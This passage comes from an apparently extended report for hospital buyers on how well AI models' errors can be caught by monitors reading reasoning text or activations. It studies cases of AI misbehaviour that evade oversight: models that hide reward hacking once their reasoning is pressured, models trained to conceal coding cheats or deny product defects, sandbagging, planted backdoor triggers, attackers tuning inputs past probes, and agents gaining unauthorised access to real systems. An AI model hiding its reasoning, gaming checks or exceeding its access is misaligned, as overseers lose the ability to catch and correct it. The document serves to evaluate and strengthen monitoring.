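Open discussion of shortcuts fell by more than half while the model apparently took more of them. If the first measure tracks the true number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. A monitor that caught every mentioned hack and no others would have caught 89% of hacks at the start and 64% at the end, and the number it missed would have risen about fourfold.

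In a comparable run, Google hid the model's thoughts, and the model used roughly as much hacking-related language as before. This suggests that pressure on the reasoning text caused the decline. This was a single small run, though, and nobody knows how large the effect would be in a commercial model.

The case shows why a hospital should judge whether its monitor still works by using cases where it knows from another source what the model did, as in the intervention and outcome-property tests, rather than by counting flags. Such tests would have detected the change in Google's run because they compare the text with the behaviour.

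Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers keep their most informative evidence out of training and use it as an independent check. Evidence from activations can also become unreliable, because training can produce models that defeat probes.

### From a flag to a corrected error

Even a monitor that keeps its catch rate prevents harm only if somebody corrects the errors it catches. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the information in a model's activations could be used to correct its mistakes automatically. The task was medical triage, deciding which patients need urgent attention, in 400 short cases. Of these, 144 contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction or an overdose in a child. A doctor wrote 200 of the cases, and the other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for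 people with low incomes. Three doctors independently decided the correct label for each case.

Qwen 2.5 7B's written answers identified 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%). A linear probe on the model's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 98.2%. Basu and colleagues subtract the first figure from the second and report a 53-point gap between the model's internal knowledge and its output.

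That number is too large. An AUC measures how well a probe ranks cases, whereas 45.1% is the share of hazards caught at one cut-off, so the difference between them has no clear meaning. The program that scored the answers also relied on keywords and often missed advice phrased in the third person, such as telling staff to contact the patient's doctor. A better program raised the model's measured share to 72.9%, which reduces the gap to 25 points by the same subtraction.

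The mix of cases may have helped the probe too. Of the doctor-written cases, 66% were hazards, compared with 6% of the real messages. A classifier that only told the two sources apart, without using any medical information, would already reach an AUC of about 0.83. The probe did much better than that, but a hospital that receives only real messages should expect less than 98.2%. The model's own answers also suggest lower performance on real messages. By the original scoring, the model recognised 47% of the hazards in the doctor-written cases but only 3 of the 12 in the real messages.

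The attempts to correct the models' errors are more informative. Basu and colleagues changed a model's activations while it was working, hoping it would then recognise hazards it had missed. They tested three methods on Qwen and a fourth on Steerling-8B, a model designed to pass its computation through thousands of named medical concepts.

| Change to the activations | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
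| --- | --- | --- |
| Steerling: change concepts linked to the hazard | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: change random concepts, for comparison | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: set 20 hazard-related features to their usual level in recognised hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: push layer 22 towards its average state in recognised hazards | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: push layer 23 the same way, twice as hard | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

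Steerling was designed for this kind of inspection, yet changing the relevant concepts did no better than changing random ones. The most successful method raised the number of hazards Qwen caught from 65 to 80, which was still only 56% by the original scoring. At a tenth of that strength, it corrected five misses but introduced five new ones.

This is strong evidence against buying a model because someone promises to repair its errors from the inside, at least with these methods on small models. It is much weaker evidence against monitoring, because a probe can flag a case for a nurse without changing the model's answer. Basu and colleagues themselves suggest using a probe as an independent safety monitor.

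The nurse still has to act in time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which sets out a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring and intervention as separate requirements. For a hospital, the number of errors corrected is

errors × catch rate × share of flags reviewed in time × share of reviewed errors put right.

Suppose a hospital uses a model that makes 40 errors a day, and its monitor catches 60% of them. If staff review three quarters of the flags before the patient gets the drug, and correct 90% of the errors they review, they correct about 16 errors a day. A rival model might make as many errors and have a monitor that catches 70% of them, but raises so many false alarms that staff review only half the flags in time. They would then correct about 13. The hospital would be worse off with the rival, even though its monitor has a higher catch rate.

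### When to measure again

Nobody has measured how quickly monitorability scores go out of date, so any fixed period, such as a year, would be arbitrary. A score describes one version of a model, one monitor and one kind of input. It stays valid while all three stay the same, which for a frequently updated model could be a matter of weeks. A hospital should measure again when any of them changes, or when it sees signs of a change it was not told about:

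| What happens | What may have gone wrong | What to measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model gets longer notes, or notes from another department | The monitor misses errors in unfamiliar inputs | Catch rate on a labelled sample of the new notes |
| The vendor releases a new version, or someone fine-tunes the model | The old probe reads the wrong activations, or the model has become less readable | Catch rate of the old probe, then of a newly trained one |
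| The reasoning text becomes shorter or cleaner | The text leaves out what drove the answer | Intervention tests on cases with known results |
| The number of flags changes for no clear reason | The model makes more or fewer errors, or the monitor sees more or fewer of them | A random sample of cases that the monitor did not flag |
| Staff fall behind with reviews | The monitor catches errors that nobody corrects in time | The share of flags reviewed before the drug is given |

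The hospital can reuse the same set of labelled orders for every new version, as long as the set is kept private so that it does not end up in a model's training data. But testing on old orders cannot reveal problems with new kinds of input.

Checking a random sample of unflagged cases is the best protection against unannounced changes. If a monitor flags 200 of 1,000 daily cases and catches 24 of 40 errors, the other 16 errors are among the 800 unflagged cases, a rate of 2%. Staff who check 20 unflagged cases a day will find about 12 errors in a month. If the catch rate halves while the number of flags stays the same, they will find about 21, which is usually enough to notice. The check takes more staff time, but it needs no access to the model's internals, so it works for closed models as well as open ones.

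### Whether rankings last longer than scores

A buyer can tolerate changing scores if the better model stays ahead. Some evidence suggests that it does when the test stays the same. Carmichael's results for Pythia 1B and Pythia 1.4B varied widely during training, but the smaller model was ahead at six of the seven stages listed above, by about 0.01 to 0.14. Further training to follow instructions would probably not change the order of the Qwen, Mistral and Llama models.

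Rankings are less dependable when the inputs change. On short prompts, Kramár and colleagues' attention probe missed 10% of attacks and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 16%. On long inputs, the probe missed 88% and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 13%. This compares monitors on a single model, so it does not prove that a ranking of models would also reverse. But a model's score depends on its monitor, and a monitor that fails on long inputs could fail worse on one model than on another. UK AISI's probes declined unevenly across its sandbagging models, which makes that more plausible.

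Rankings are probably more stable than scores between similar versions of the same models, but not across different tasks, inputs or monitors. The size of the gap between models also affects whether a ranking holds. Before buying, a hospital could measure each model on two kinds of its own notes, such as short referrals and full records, at the same flag rate. Suppose the monitor catches 60% of one model's errors on referrals and 52% on full records, and 41% and 35% of the other's. The first model's lead is larger than either model's change between the two kinds of notes, so it will probably survive a moderate change in use. If the figures are instead 60% and 38% for one model and 50% and 47% for the other, the ranking reverses between the two kinds of notes, and the hospital should choose according to which kind the model will mostly read.

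## What monitorability costs in performance

A model whose errors are easier to catch may also make more of them, or cost more to run. The monitorability tax is the performance or money that a developer or buyer gives up for a model that is easier to monitor. Guan and colleagues found a way to give up money rather than performance. At the same level of capability, a smaller model that reasons for longer can be easier to monitor than a larger one that reasons briefly, because it has to write down more of its work, which a monitor can read. However, the smaller model uses more computation for each answer.

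Suppose the larger model costs $20 per million tokens and writes 1,000 tokens about each drug order, while the smaller model costs $10 per million tokens but needs 4,000 tokens to be equally accurate. Each order then costs 2 cents with the larger model and 4 cents with the smaller one. A hospital with 1,000 orders a day would pay an extra $20 a day for the smaller model, which is worth paying if the monitor catches one more dangerous dose a month. At the same cost per answer, a shop that answers ten million customer questions a day would pay an extra $200,000 a day, and its missed errors would do far less damage. The delay may matter more to the hospital than the money, because a doctor has to wait while the model writes four times as much text.

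This trade is possible only if a smaller model can reach the required capability, which may not be true for the hardest tasks. A buyer can also spend the money on the monitor. Guan and colleagues found that extra computation for a weak monitor helped more when the monitor could read the agent's reasoning text. Spending on the monitor doesn't change the model, so it adds no errors.

### Why more capable models are harder to monitor

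In November 2026, OpenAI published a study of how each stage of a model's development affects monitorability. The researchers measured no-CoT capability and CoT controllability, which they call imperfect proxies for monitorability.

| Stage of development | What the study found |
| --- | --- |
| Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text | Models that predict text better can do more reasoning without writing it down |
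| Architecture, the design of the network | Some changes have the same effect |
| Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers | It can give a model more control over its reasoning text |
| Training on text that models wrote | It can also increase this control |

OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning text as they become more intelligent.

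The pretraining result is the hardest for a developer to avoid. The study measures how well a model predicts text by its perplexity,

perplexity = e^(average loss).

A model with an average loss of 2.3 has a perplexity of about 10, meaning it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. If its loss falls to 2.0, its perplexity falls to about 7.4. Pretraining aims to lower perplexity, so a developer can't keep it high to help monitoring without making the model worse at nearly everything. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a December LessWrong post (draganover, 2026), collects evidence that perplexity correlates strongly with what models can do without a chain of thought. It asks every leading developer to publish the relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has done. Perplexity is a poorer guide to what a monitor can read from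 activations, because the error signal in Carmichael's Pythia models disappeared and sometimes returned while their predictions improved.

The result on reinforcement learning is the opposite of what OpenAI found in its March 2026 study, where further training seemed to lower controllability. In September, Tomek Korbak, then a researcher at the company, said that controllability had risen during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with previous models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, offers a partial explanation in an essay that *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes. Models now mix their reasoning with software tool use and messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, which makes it harder to separate the text they train on from the reasoning they want to leave alone.

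### The dispute over recurrent depth in Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released Astra, the technology news site The Information reported that the company had built it with a technique called recurrent depth. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, passes its activations through the same layers several times for each token instead of once. If the whole stack repeats, then

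effective depth = number of layers × number of loops.

The largest of ByteDance's open-weight Ouro models has 48 layers and normally loops through them four times, giving it an effective depth of 192 layers. The loops add no parameters. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that this is commercially appealing because a developer gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. But the loops also increase the model's opaque serial depth, so less of its reasoning has to appear in text.

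Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, wrote that this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He gathered from the article that Astra used only limited recurrence, but he mainly worried that developers would add more loops until models reasoned almost entirely in their activations. He also noted that the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' reasoning text, and that agents able to reason privately could have faked a much more convincing record of their actions. Alex Mallen argued that the change made it harder for outsiders to know whether OpenAI was being safe.

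Pachocki replied within hours that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He agreed that monitoring reasoning text was fragile and getting worse, but said the reasons did not depend on changes in architecture. Korbak attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence. According to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI disputed The Information's report and said it had not intended Astra to write out less of its reasoning. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny using recurrence. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the news very bad if true, welcomed the clarification and said the architecture was less bad than he had assumed.

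The critics therefore had good reason to fear Astra's successors, though largely not Astra itself. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki and his co-authors asked developers in the 2025 joint paper to evaluate and report monitorability. Pachocki also warned against a race into unmonitorability. OpenAI says it will not accept further losses of monitorability beyond some limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it has not said what the limit is. If more loops make a model better or cheaper, any company that limits them to preserve monitorability will have a weaker or more expensive model than rivals that don't.

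There is also reason to think that capability does not explain the whole decline. *Astra is hard to monitor* estimates that a model of Astra's general ability should manage maths problems of 5 to 9 minutes without writing, but UK AISI measured about 30 minutes. AISI warned that its figure might be too high because Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI's November study fits either account because it found that better pretraining and some architectural changes both improve reasoning without text. To separate the two causes, OpenAI would have to train a version of Astra without the loops and compare it with the original.

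A hospital choosing between Astra and an older model can test both without knowing what made Astra harder to monitor. But the cause determines how much performance buyers will have to give up for monitorability in future. If the loops are mostly responsible, a developer could leave them out and accept a slightly weaker or more expensive model. If greater capability itself makes models harder to monitor, a buyer who wants readable reasoning may have to settle for a less capable model, unless developers find a way to train for monitorability.

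### What more loops do to reasoning text

Looped models are not necessarily hard to monitor. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) ran two small Ouro models with four, six and eight loops on eight tasks. In five of the tasks, the user's message included the right answer as a guess, and a monitor checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned relying on it. The other three tasks added a condition that the model should take into account. The score worked like those in OpenAI's intervention tests. Wang and colleagues also ran stress tests, prompting the model to hide the guess or condition, or to evade a monitor looking for it.

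More loops reduced the scores on three of the eight tasks in the stress tests. These are the results for the smaller model when the prompt told it to hide the guess:

| Task | Monitorability score with 4 loops | With 8 loops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

On the other five tasks, monitors that read the reasoning text did about as well at every depth. But on three of those tasks, monitors that judged the models by their actions did significantly worse with more loops.

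On most tasks, the models solved about as many problems with six or eight loops as with four, so their monitorability scores fell with little gain in accuracy. Four loops is Ouro's default, and a model trained from the start to use eight might gain more accuracy, and its monitorability might fall by a larger or smaller amount.

Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary models of similar size or depth and found no evidence that the looped ones were systematically harder to monitor. The models also differed in training data and methods, so this comparison is less reliable than the one within Ouro. The Ouro models have at most 2.6 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about Astra. Still, a hospital should test a looped model rather than reject it merely because it uses loops. Some test documents should contain a hidden instruction to conceal something, since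 an attacker could plant one in a real document.

### Training a model to be easier to monitor

Developers might also reduce the tax through training. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for writing reasoning that helps to predict its own answer. For each prompt, the model writes several pairs of reasoning text and answer. The program then calculates how likely each answer is after its own reasoning text, and how likely it is on average after all the texts for that prompt. For a one-token answer, the reward is

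reward = ln(probability after its own text / average probability after all the texts).

Suppose the model writes four texts, and an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own text and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the others. The average is 0.3, so the reward is ln(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the answer has a probability of 0.8 after every text, the reward is zero, because reading the text does not help predict the model's answer.

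The method focuses on the least informative texts. It also penalises the model for changing which answers follow from a given text, so it can't easily earn the reward by inventing a private code. The reward does not depend on a monitor's verdict, so the model does not learn to satisfy a particular monitor.

Anwar and colleagues tested it on two models that researchers had trained to hide bad behaviour. One cheated on coding tasks, and the other, a customer-support model, denied product defects.

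| | Coding, before | Coding, after | Support, before | Support, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs with the bad behaviour | 86.3% | 26.6% | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Share of those runs that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% | 39.5% | 93.1% |
| Bad runs missed, per 1,000 | 851 | 167 | 336 | 17 |
| Average length of reasoning text, in tokens | 53 | 237 | 124 | 122 |

Both models misbehaved less often, and the monitor caught a larger share of the remaining misbehavior. The coding model's share of correct solutions also rose, from 11.2% to 48.6%. Its reasoning became more than four times as long, but length alone does not explain why the monitor caught more. When Anwar and colleagues simply rewarded the model for writing more, its reasoning grew to about the same length, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating.

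These are repairs to models that researchers had damaged on purpose, so a normal model has less to gain. On a set of ethical judgements, the same training roughly doubled the length of an undamaged model's reasoning, but the share of texts containing a passage that clearly affected the answer rose only from 15% to 18%, which is within the margin of error. The results for harmful requests were better. A small DeepSeek model wrote 11% less, gave fewer unsafe answers, and became easier to monitor through both its text and its activations.

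Developers encourage short reasoning because it saves money. In the experiment closest to commercial practice, Anwar and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b to reason more briefly, and its average monitorability rating on a set of difficult science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Their method then recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the token savings. On competition maths it recovered only 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the savings, but the model's accuracy there did not suffer. A vendor could therefore keep most of the savings from short reasoning and still restore some of the lost monitorability.

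Other work also suggests that better performance and better monitorability can go together. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that training a model to produce safe-looking answers can make its reasoning look safe too, even when the monitor used in training has no access to that reasoning. Two changes to the training improved both monitorability and task performance compared with the usual method. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers can increase monitorability even when that isn't the goal. Allowing longer texts during training may reduce that gain even when it improves performance. An increase in monitorability is compatible with OpenAI's finding that reinforcement learning can increase controllability, because a model may usually write down its reasoning and still be better able to leave things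 out when prompted to.

Anwar and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out how well the gains hold up under further training and deliberate attempts at evasion. Their results so far show that the performance loss can be smaller than a comparison of existing products suggests, but if a model is closed, only its vendor can do the training that reduces the loss.

### A model designed to be interpretable

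Developers can also design a model from the start so that people can inspect its computation. In the triage study by Basu and colleagues, Steerling-8B, a model of this kind, missed 85 of the 132 hazards in the doctor-written cases, while Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary model of similar size, missed 70.

The design may not explain the whole gap, because different companies trained the two models on different data. Both figures also come from the unreliable keyword-based scoring. But if the gap is real, a hospital that chose Steerling would start with 21% more missed hazards, and a monitor would have to make up the difference. Rudin's short list of rules for criminal justice had no such gap.

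### How many extra errors monitorability is worth

A buyer can put the tax and the benefit into one calculation. Let e be a model's error rate, c the catch rate of its monitor, H the harm from an error that nobody catches, and R the cost of review per case. A buyer should prefer model B to model A when

e_B(1 − c_B)H + R_B < e_A(1 − c_A)H + R_A.

Each side adds the expected harm from missed errors to the cost of review. If one model costs more to run, the difference can go into R as well. When R is the same for both models, H cancels out, and B is the better choice as long as

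e_B / e_A < (1 − c_A) / (1 − c_B).

High stakes alone do not justify accepting more errors for the sake of monitorability, because a missed error does more harm in a hospital than in a shop whichever model made it. High stakes do justify spending more on review and computation.

Carmichael's results show that better observability offsets only a small increase in errors. At a 10% flag rate, his probe alone caught 11.4% of Mistral 7B's errors and 9.7% of Llama 3.1 8B's. If output confidence catches another 30% of each model's errors, the totals are 41.4% and 39.7%. Mistral can then err up to 2.9% more often than Llama (0.603/0.586 = 1.029) before it leaves more errors uncaught. If Llama gets 50 of 1,000 drug orders wrong, Mistral loses its advantage at about 51.5 wrong orders.

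The 30% is an assumption, but changing it doesn't affect the conclusion much. At 60%, Mistral could err up to 5.9% more often. Both limits are also too small for a hospital to check. By the usual statistical standards, it would need about 360,000 labelled orders for each model to tell an error rate of 5% from one that is 2.9% higher. Testing both models on the same orders would reduce the number needed, but probably not enough.

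The limit rises quickly as the gap between catch rates grows:

| Catch rate for B | Catch rate for A | How often B may err, compared with A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 41.4% (Mistral 7B) | 39.7% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 1.03 times |
| 50% | 40% | 1.2 times |
| 60% | 40% | 1.5 times |
| 80% | 40% | 3 times |
| 93.1% (support model after repair) | 39.5% (before repair) | 8.8 times |

By the same formula, if a monitor caught 40% of the hazards that Qwen missed, Steerling's monitor would have to catch at least 51% of the hazards that Steerling missed to make up for the model's lower accuracy. That target would be hard but possible to reach for a model designed for inspection.

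Review costs can reverse the choice between two models even when one lets through far fewer errors. Suppose model A gets 40 of 1,000 daily orders wrong and its monitor catches 40% of the errors, so 24 get through. Model B gets 60 wrong, but its monitor catches 80%, so 12 get through. If each missed error costs $500 on average, B saves $6,000 a day. But if B's monitor also sends 200 more orders a day for review than A's, the saving disappears once a review costs $30. A quick check by a pharmacist might cost less than that, but having a doctor reread the whole record could easily cost more.

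The formula assumes that staff correct every error the monitor catches and that missed errors are equally harmful for both models. If staff correct only some of the flagged errors, c should be the share of errors they correct. If B's monitor catches mostly trivial mistakes and misses the tenfold overdoses, the hospital should calculate the result separately for serious errors.

For everyday errors such as wrong doses, buyers should give internal monitorability very little weight today if the evidence is a general score for how readable a model's activations are. Such a score might help a buyer choose between two otherwise equal models, but it does not justify choosing a noticeably less accurate one. Reasoning text should get more weight when the model is an agent and the concern is misbehaviour, because monitors that read this text can catch much more than monitors that see only actions.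 Even then, the weight should depend on catch rates that the buyer or an auditor has measured at the same flag rate. If a hospital finds on its own cases that monitoring catches 80% of one model's errors and 40% of another's, it could choose the first model even if that model made twice as many errors, and a third fewer errors would go uncaught.

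## Who can read the internals of open and closed models

A monitor that could catch 60% of a model's errors does not help a hospital that cannot run it. The monitors a hospital can run depend on how much of the model's internals it can access.

### Five levels of access

| Level | What a monitor can use | Who has it for a closed model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs only | Answers, actions and sometimes output probabilities | Every customer |
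| Summarised reasoning | A short account of the reasoning text | Customers, if the vendor offers it |
| Full reasoning text | Every token the model wrote before answering | The vendor, and evaluators it chooses |
| Activations through the vendor | Scores from probes on the vendor's servers | The vendor, and customers if it passes on the scores |
| Full weights | Activations at every layer, for any input | The vendor |

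Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can immediately read its internals and the full text of its reasoning. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed customers only summaries of their main models' reasoning, partly to protect the full text from rivals. Vendors can change these terms with any release, so a buyer should check them for the exact model. Evaluators get more access than customers, but only for a short time. METR (2026) could see the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days before its release, and Apollo Research had two days with Astra's reasoning.

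A summary of a model's reasoning can leave out the sentence a monitor needs to catch a problem. If the model writes "No weight on file, assume 70 kg" and the summary mentions only a dose calculation based on the patient's record, the monitor can't see that the weight was a guess. A catch rate measured on full reasoning text is therefore weak evidence of how well a monitor will work on summaries. A hospital should test the monitor on the kind of text it will receive.

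A hospital could benefit from a closed model's activations without receiving them. It could send the vendor several hundred labelled drug orders, and the vendor could train a probe on its own servers and return a score with each answer. To check the probe, the hospital would submit a few hundred more orders without telling the vendor which ones contain errors, then count how many of the errors get a high score. Google DeepMind's probes for cyberattack requests show that this kind of monitoring is technically feasible on a commercial model. But the hospital would have to share patient data, and the vendor would have to retrain the probe for every new version of the model.

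### What open weights allow and what they cost

Someone who downloads a model can attach a probe to any layer and keep the same version indefinitely. An auditor can confirm that the model hasn't changed by calculating its cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if even one parameter does. She can then repeat her tests on the same model years later.

A fixed version also makes old cases easier to investigate. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) reconstructed a model's internal state by running the original text through it again. Their monitors worked almost exactly as well on the reconstruction as on the live computation. A hospital would therefore need to keep only the text of each case, not the activations. With a closed model, only the vendor can reconstruct the internal state, and only until it deletes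 the old version.

But a fixed model keeps its faults. The hospital has to find out for itself about new drug warnings and newly discovered weaknesses, and it has to test the monitor again if it replaces the model with another version.

It also has to pay for hardware and staff. The memory a model needs is

gigabytes = parameters in billions × bytes per parameter.

At two bytes per parameter, a model with 32 billion parameters needs 64 GB and fits on one 80 GB chip. Qwen3.5-397B needs 794 GB, or about 12 such chips with some room for the calculations. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour, an engineer costs $200,000 a year, and each hospital has 1,000 drug orders a day:

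| | 32 billion parameters, one hospital | 397 billion, one hospital | 397 billion, shared by 20 hospitals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips, per year | $17,520 | $210,240 | $210,240 |
| Engineer, per year | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost per order | $0.60 | $1.12 | $0.06 |

The prices are assumptions, and the true cost is probably higher because one engineer can't cover nights and holidays. A single hospital would pay far more per order than the few cents a vendor's service might cost. A group of hospitals could come close to that price if the same chips can handle all their orders.

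Companies can also run open models on rented machines. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes how Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models on a US provider's machines. One use is an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts. A buyer who wants to read activations must control the software on the rented machines, because a hosting service that returns only text gives no more access to them than a closed vendor does.

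### Chinese open-weight models and the question of origin

Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published an investigation into why American companies use them. The committees found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading ones, and that the United States has no open-weight alternative at the price and performance companies want (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

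Open-weight models have usually been some months behind closed ones in capability. The chairs say that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be six months behind in critical areas of national security, particularly cybersecurity. In September, an American developer reported that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. This comparison is little help in judging how well an open model reads patient notes, so a hospital would have to measure the gap on that task itself.

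The chairs also warn that the origin of a model is hard to trace. Anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from. A hash can prove that a hospital has the same files as its auditor, but not who trained the model or on what data. The investigation described in the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) also covered unauthorised distillation, or training a model on the outputs of another company's model without permission. The chairs say federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect such outputs. A buyer could inspect every parameter without finding a record of this.

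Access to the weights also doesn't show that a model is safe. If someone has trained the model to misbehave only when a certain phrase appears in a patient's notes, a hospital that doesn't know the phrase has no examples for training a probe. The chairs warn that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. Attackers can also download the same weights and practise until an attack gets past a probe similar to the hospital's.

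Some of the dangers in the chairs' report have little to do with which model a hospital chooses. For example, anyone can remove an open-weight model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computation, and a criminal who does so threatens every hospital, including those that use closed models.

The chairs' 12 recommendations include a "bill of materials" for AI and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). A bill of materials that lists the models inside a product would help buyers trace where those models came from. Under a ban, a grid operator could still use open-weight models from elsewhere, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma or France's Mistral. If the chairs are right about the lack of a competitive American alternative, the operator would have to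 give up more performance or spend more money to have access to the weights.

A closed vendor's continuing control over its model can also count as a security risk. In September 2026, a US appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That dispute concerned military use, but any closed vendor can change a model after a hospital has tested it. If the hospital instead downloads a model and runs it on a secure system, nobody can change that copy remotely, although the developer may have built in unwanted behaviour during training.

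### Monitoring by the vendor

For a closed model, the vendor does most of the internal monitoring. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has an appendix on how the company monitors its own use of its models. It covers automated reviews after the event, tests of those reviews, ways to block actions in advance, and important limitations. A hospital can learn from it how carefully the vendor monitors itself, but not whether anyone would catch a wrong dose, because the report is about catastrophic harm.

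A vendor can also miss incidents in its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which the company believed its models could have had internet access. The search found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case.

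Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those and found no new case of similar severity. A customer could not have done this search. Anthropic noticed the gap only because it was preparing material for an outside reviewer.

### What outside reviewers can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) made the first full case for giving auditors white-box access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and observe outputs. White-box access lets her use the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output, to search for an input that makes the model fail instead of guessing. She can also train the model a little more to see whether a dangerous ability that seemed absent comes back.

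Casper and colleagues add a category they call outside-the-box access, which covers documents, training data and the developer's own test results. This helps an auditor decide what to test. Because an audit's findings depend so much on access, they say auditors should disclose what access they had and what methods they used.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum because, for any type of model, it gives concrete evidence of how a particular system behaves and works. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument. An auditor can estimate a model's error rate from outputs alone, but not how many more errors a probe would catch.

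Since then, outside reviewers have gained considerable access, much of it to documents and internal results. In 2025, Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, but Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

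These reviews have found weaknesses. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk in question was very low, but thought the report's evidence did not establish this.

A buyer who reads only the public version of a vendor's report can miss signs of weak monitoring. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another section, on misalignment, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the August report, before the new access began. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".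 Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

Giving reviewers more access doesn't always give the public more evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive internal data but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could still disclose that there were redactions and share its main conclusions about risk. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early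 warning threshold.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI and can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement.

A hospital has a simpler question, which is how well a probe on the model's activations would catch ordinary errors such as wrong doses. An auditor could answer it without revealing many of the vendor's secrets. She could run the hospital's labelled orders through the vendor's model, train a probe on the activations, and report what share of the errors it catches when it flags an agreed share of orders. Another auditor could repeat the test. The METR reviews can't replace this test because they cover catastrophic risks rather than ordinary errors.

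### Whether anything can replace access

Oldfield, Im and colleagues tested how much a monitor gains from access to the computations that produced an answer. They used four open-weight models with 12 to 32 billion parameters. In one test, a model judged whether the writer of an online post had behaved badly, and the user hinted at an answer. In another, the model decided whether to accept a code change, and the researchers hid an instruction in the material telling it to accept. Monitors had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint or instruction.

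Each monitor was a small add-on to the model that became active after the answer and read the activations stored from the conversation. For comparison, the researchers also trained monitors on altered replays of the same conversations. These monitors still had to predict what had happened in the original run. The AUCs for the test with the hint were:

| What the monitor used | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
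| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activations from the original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
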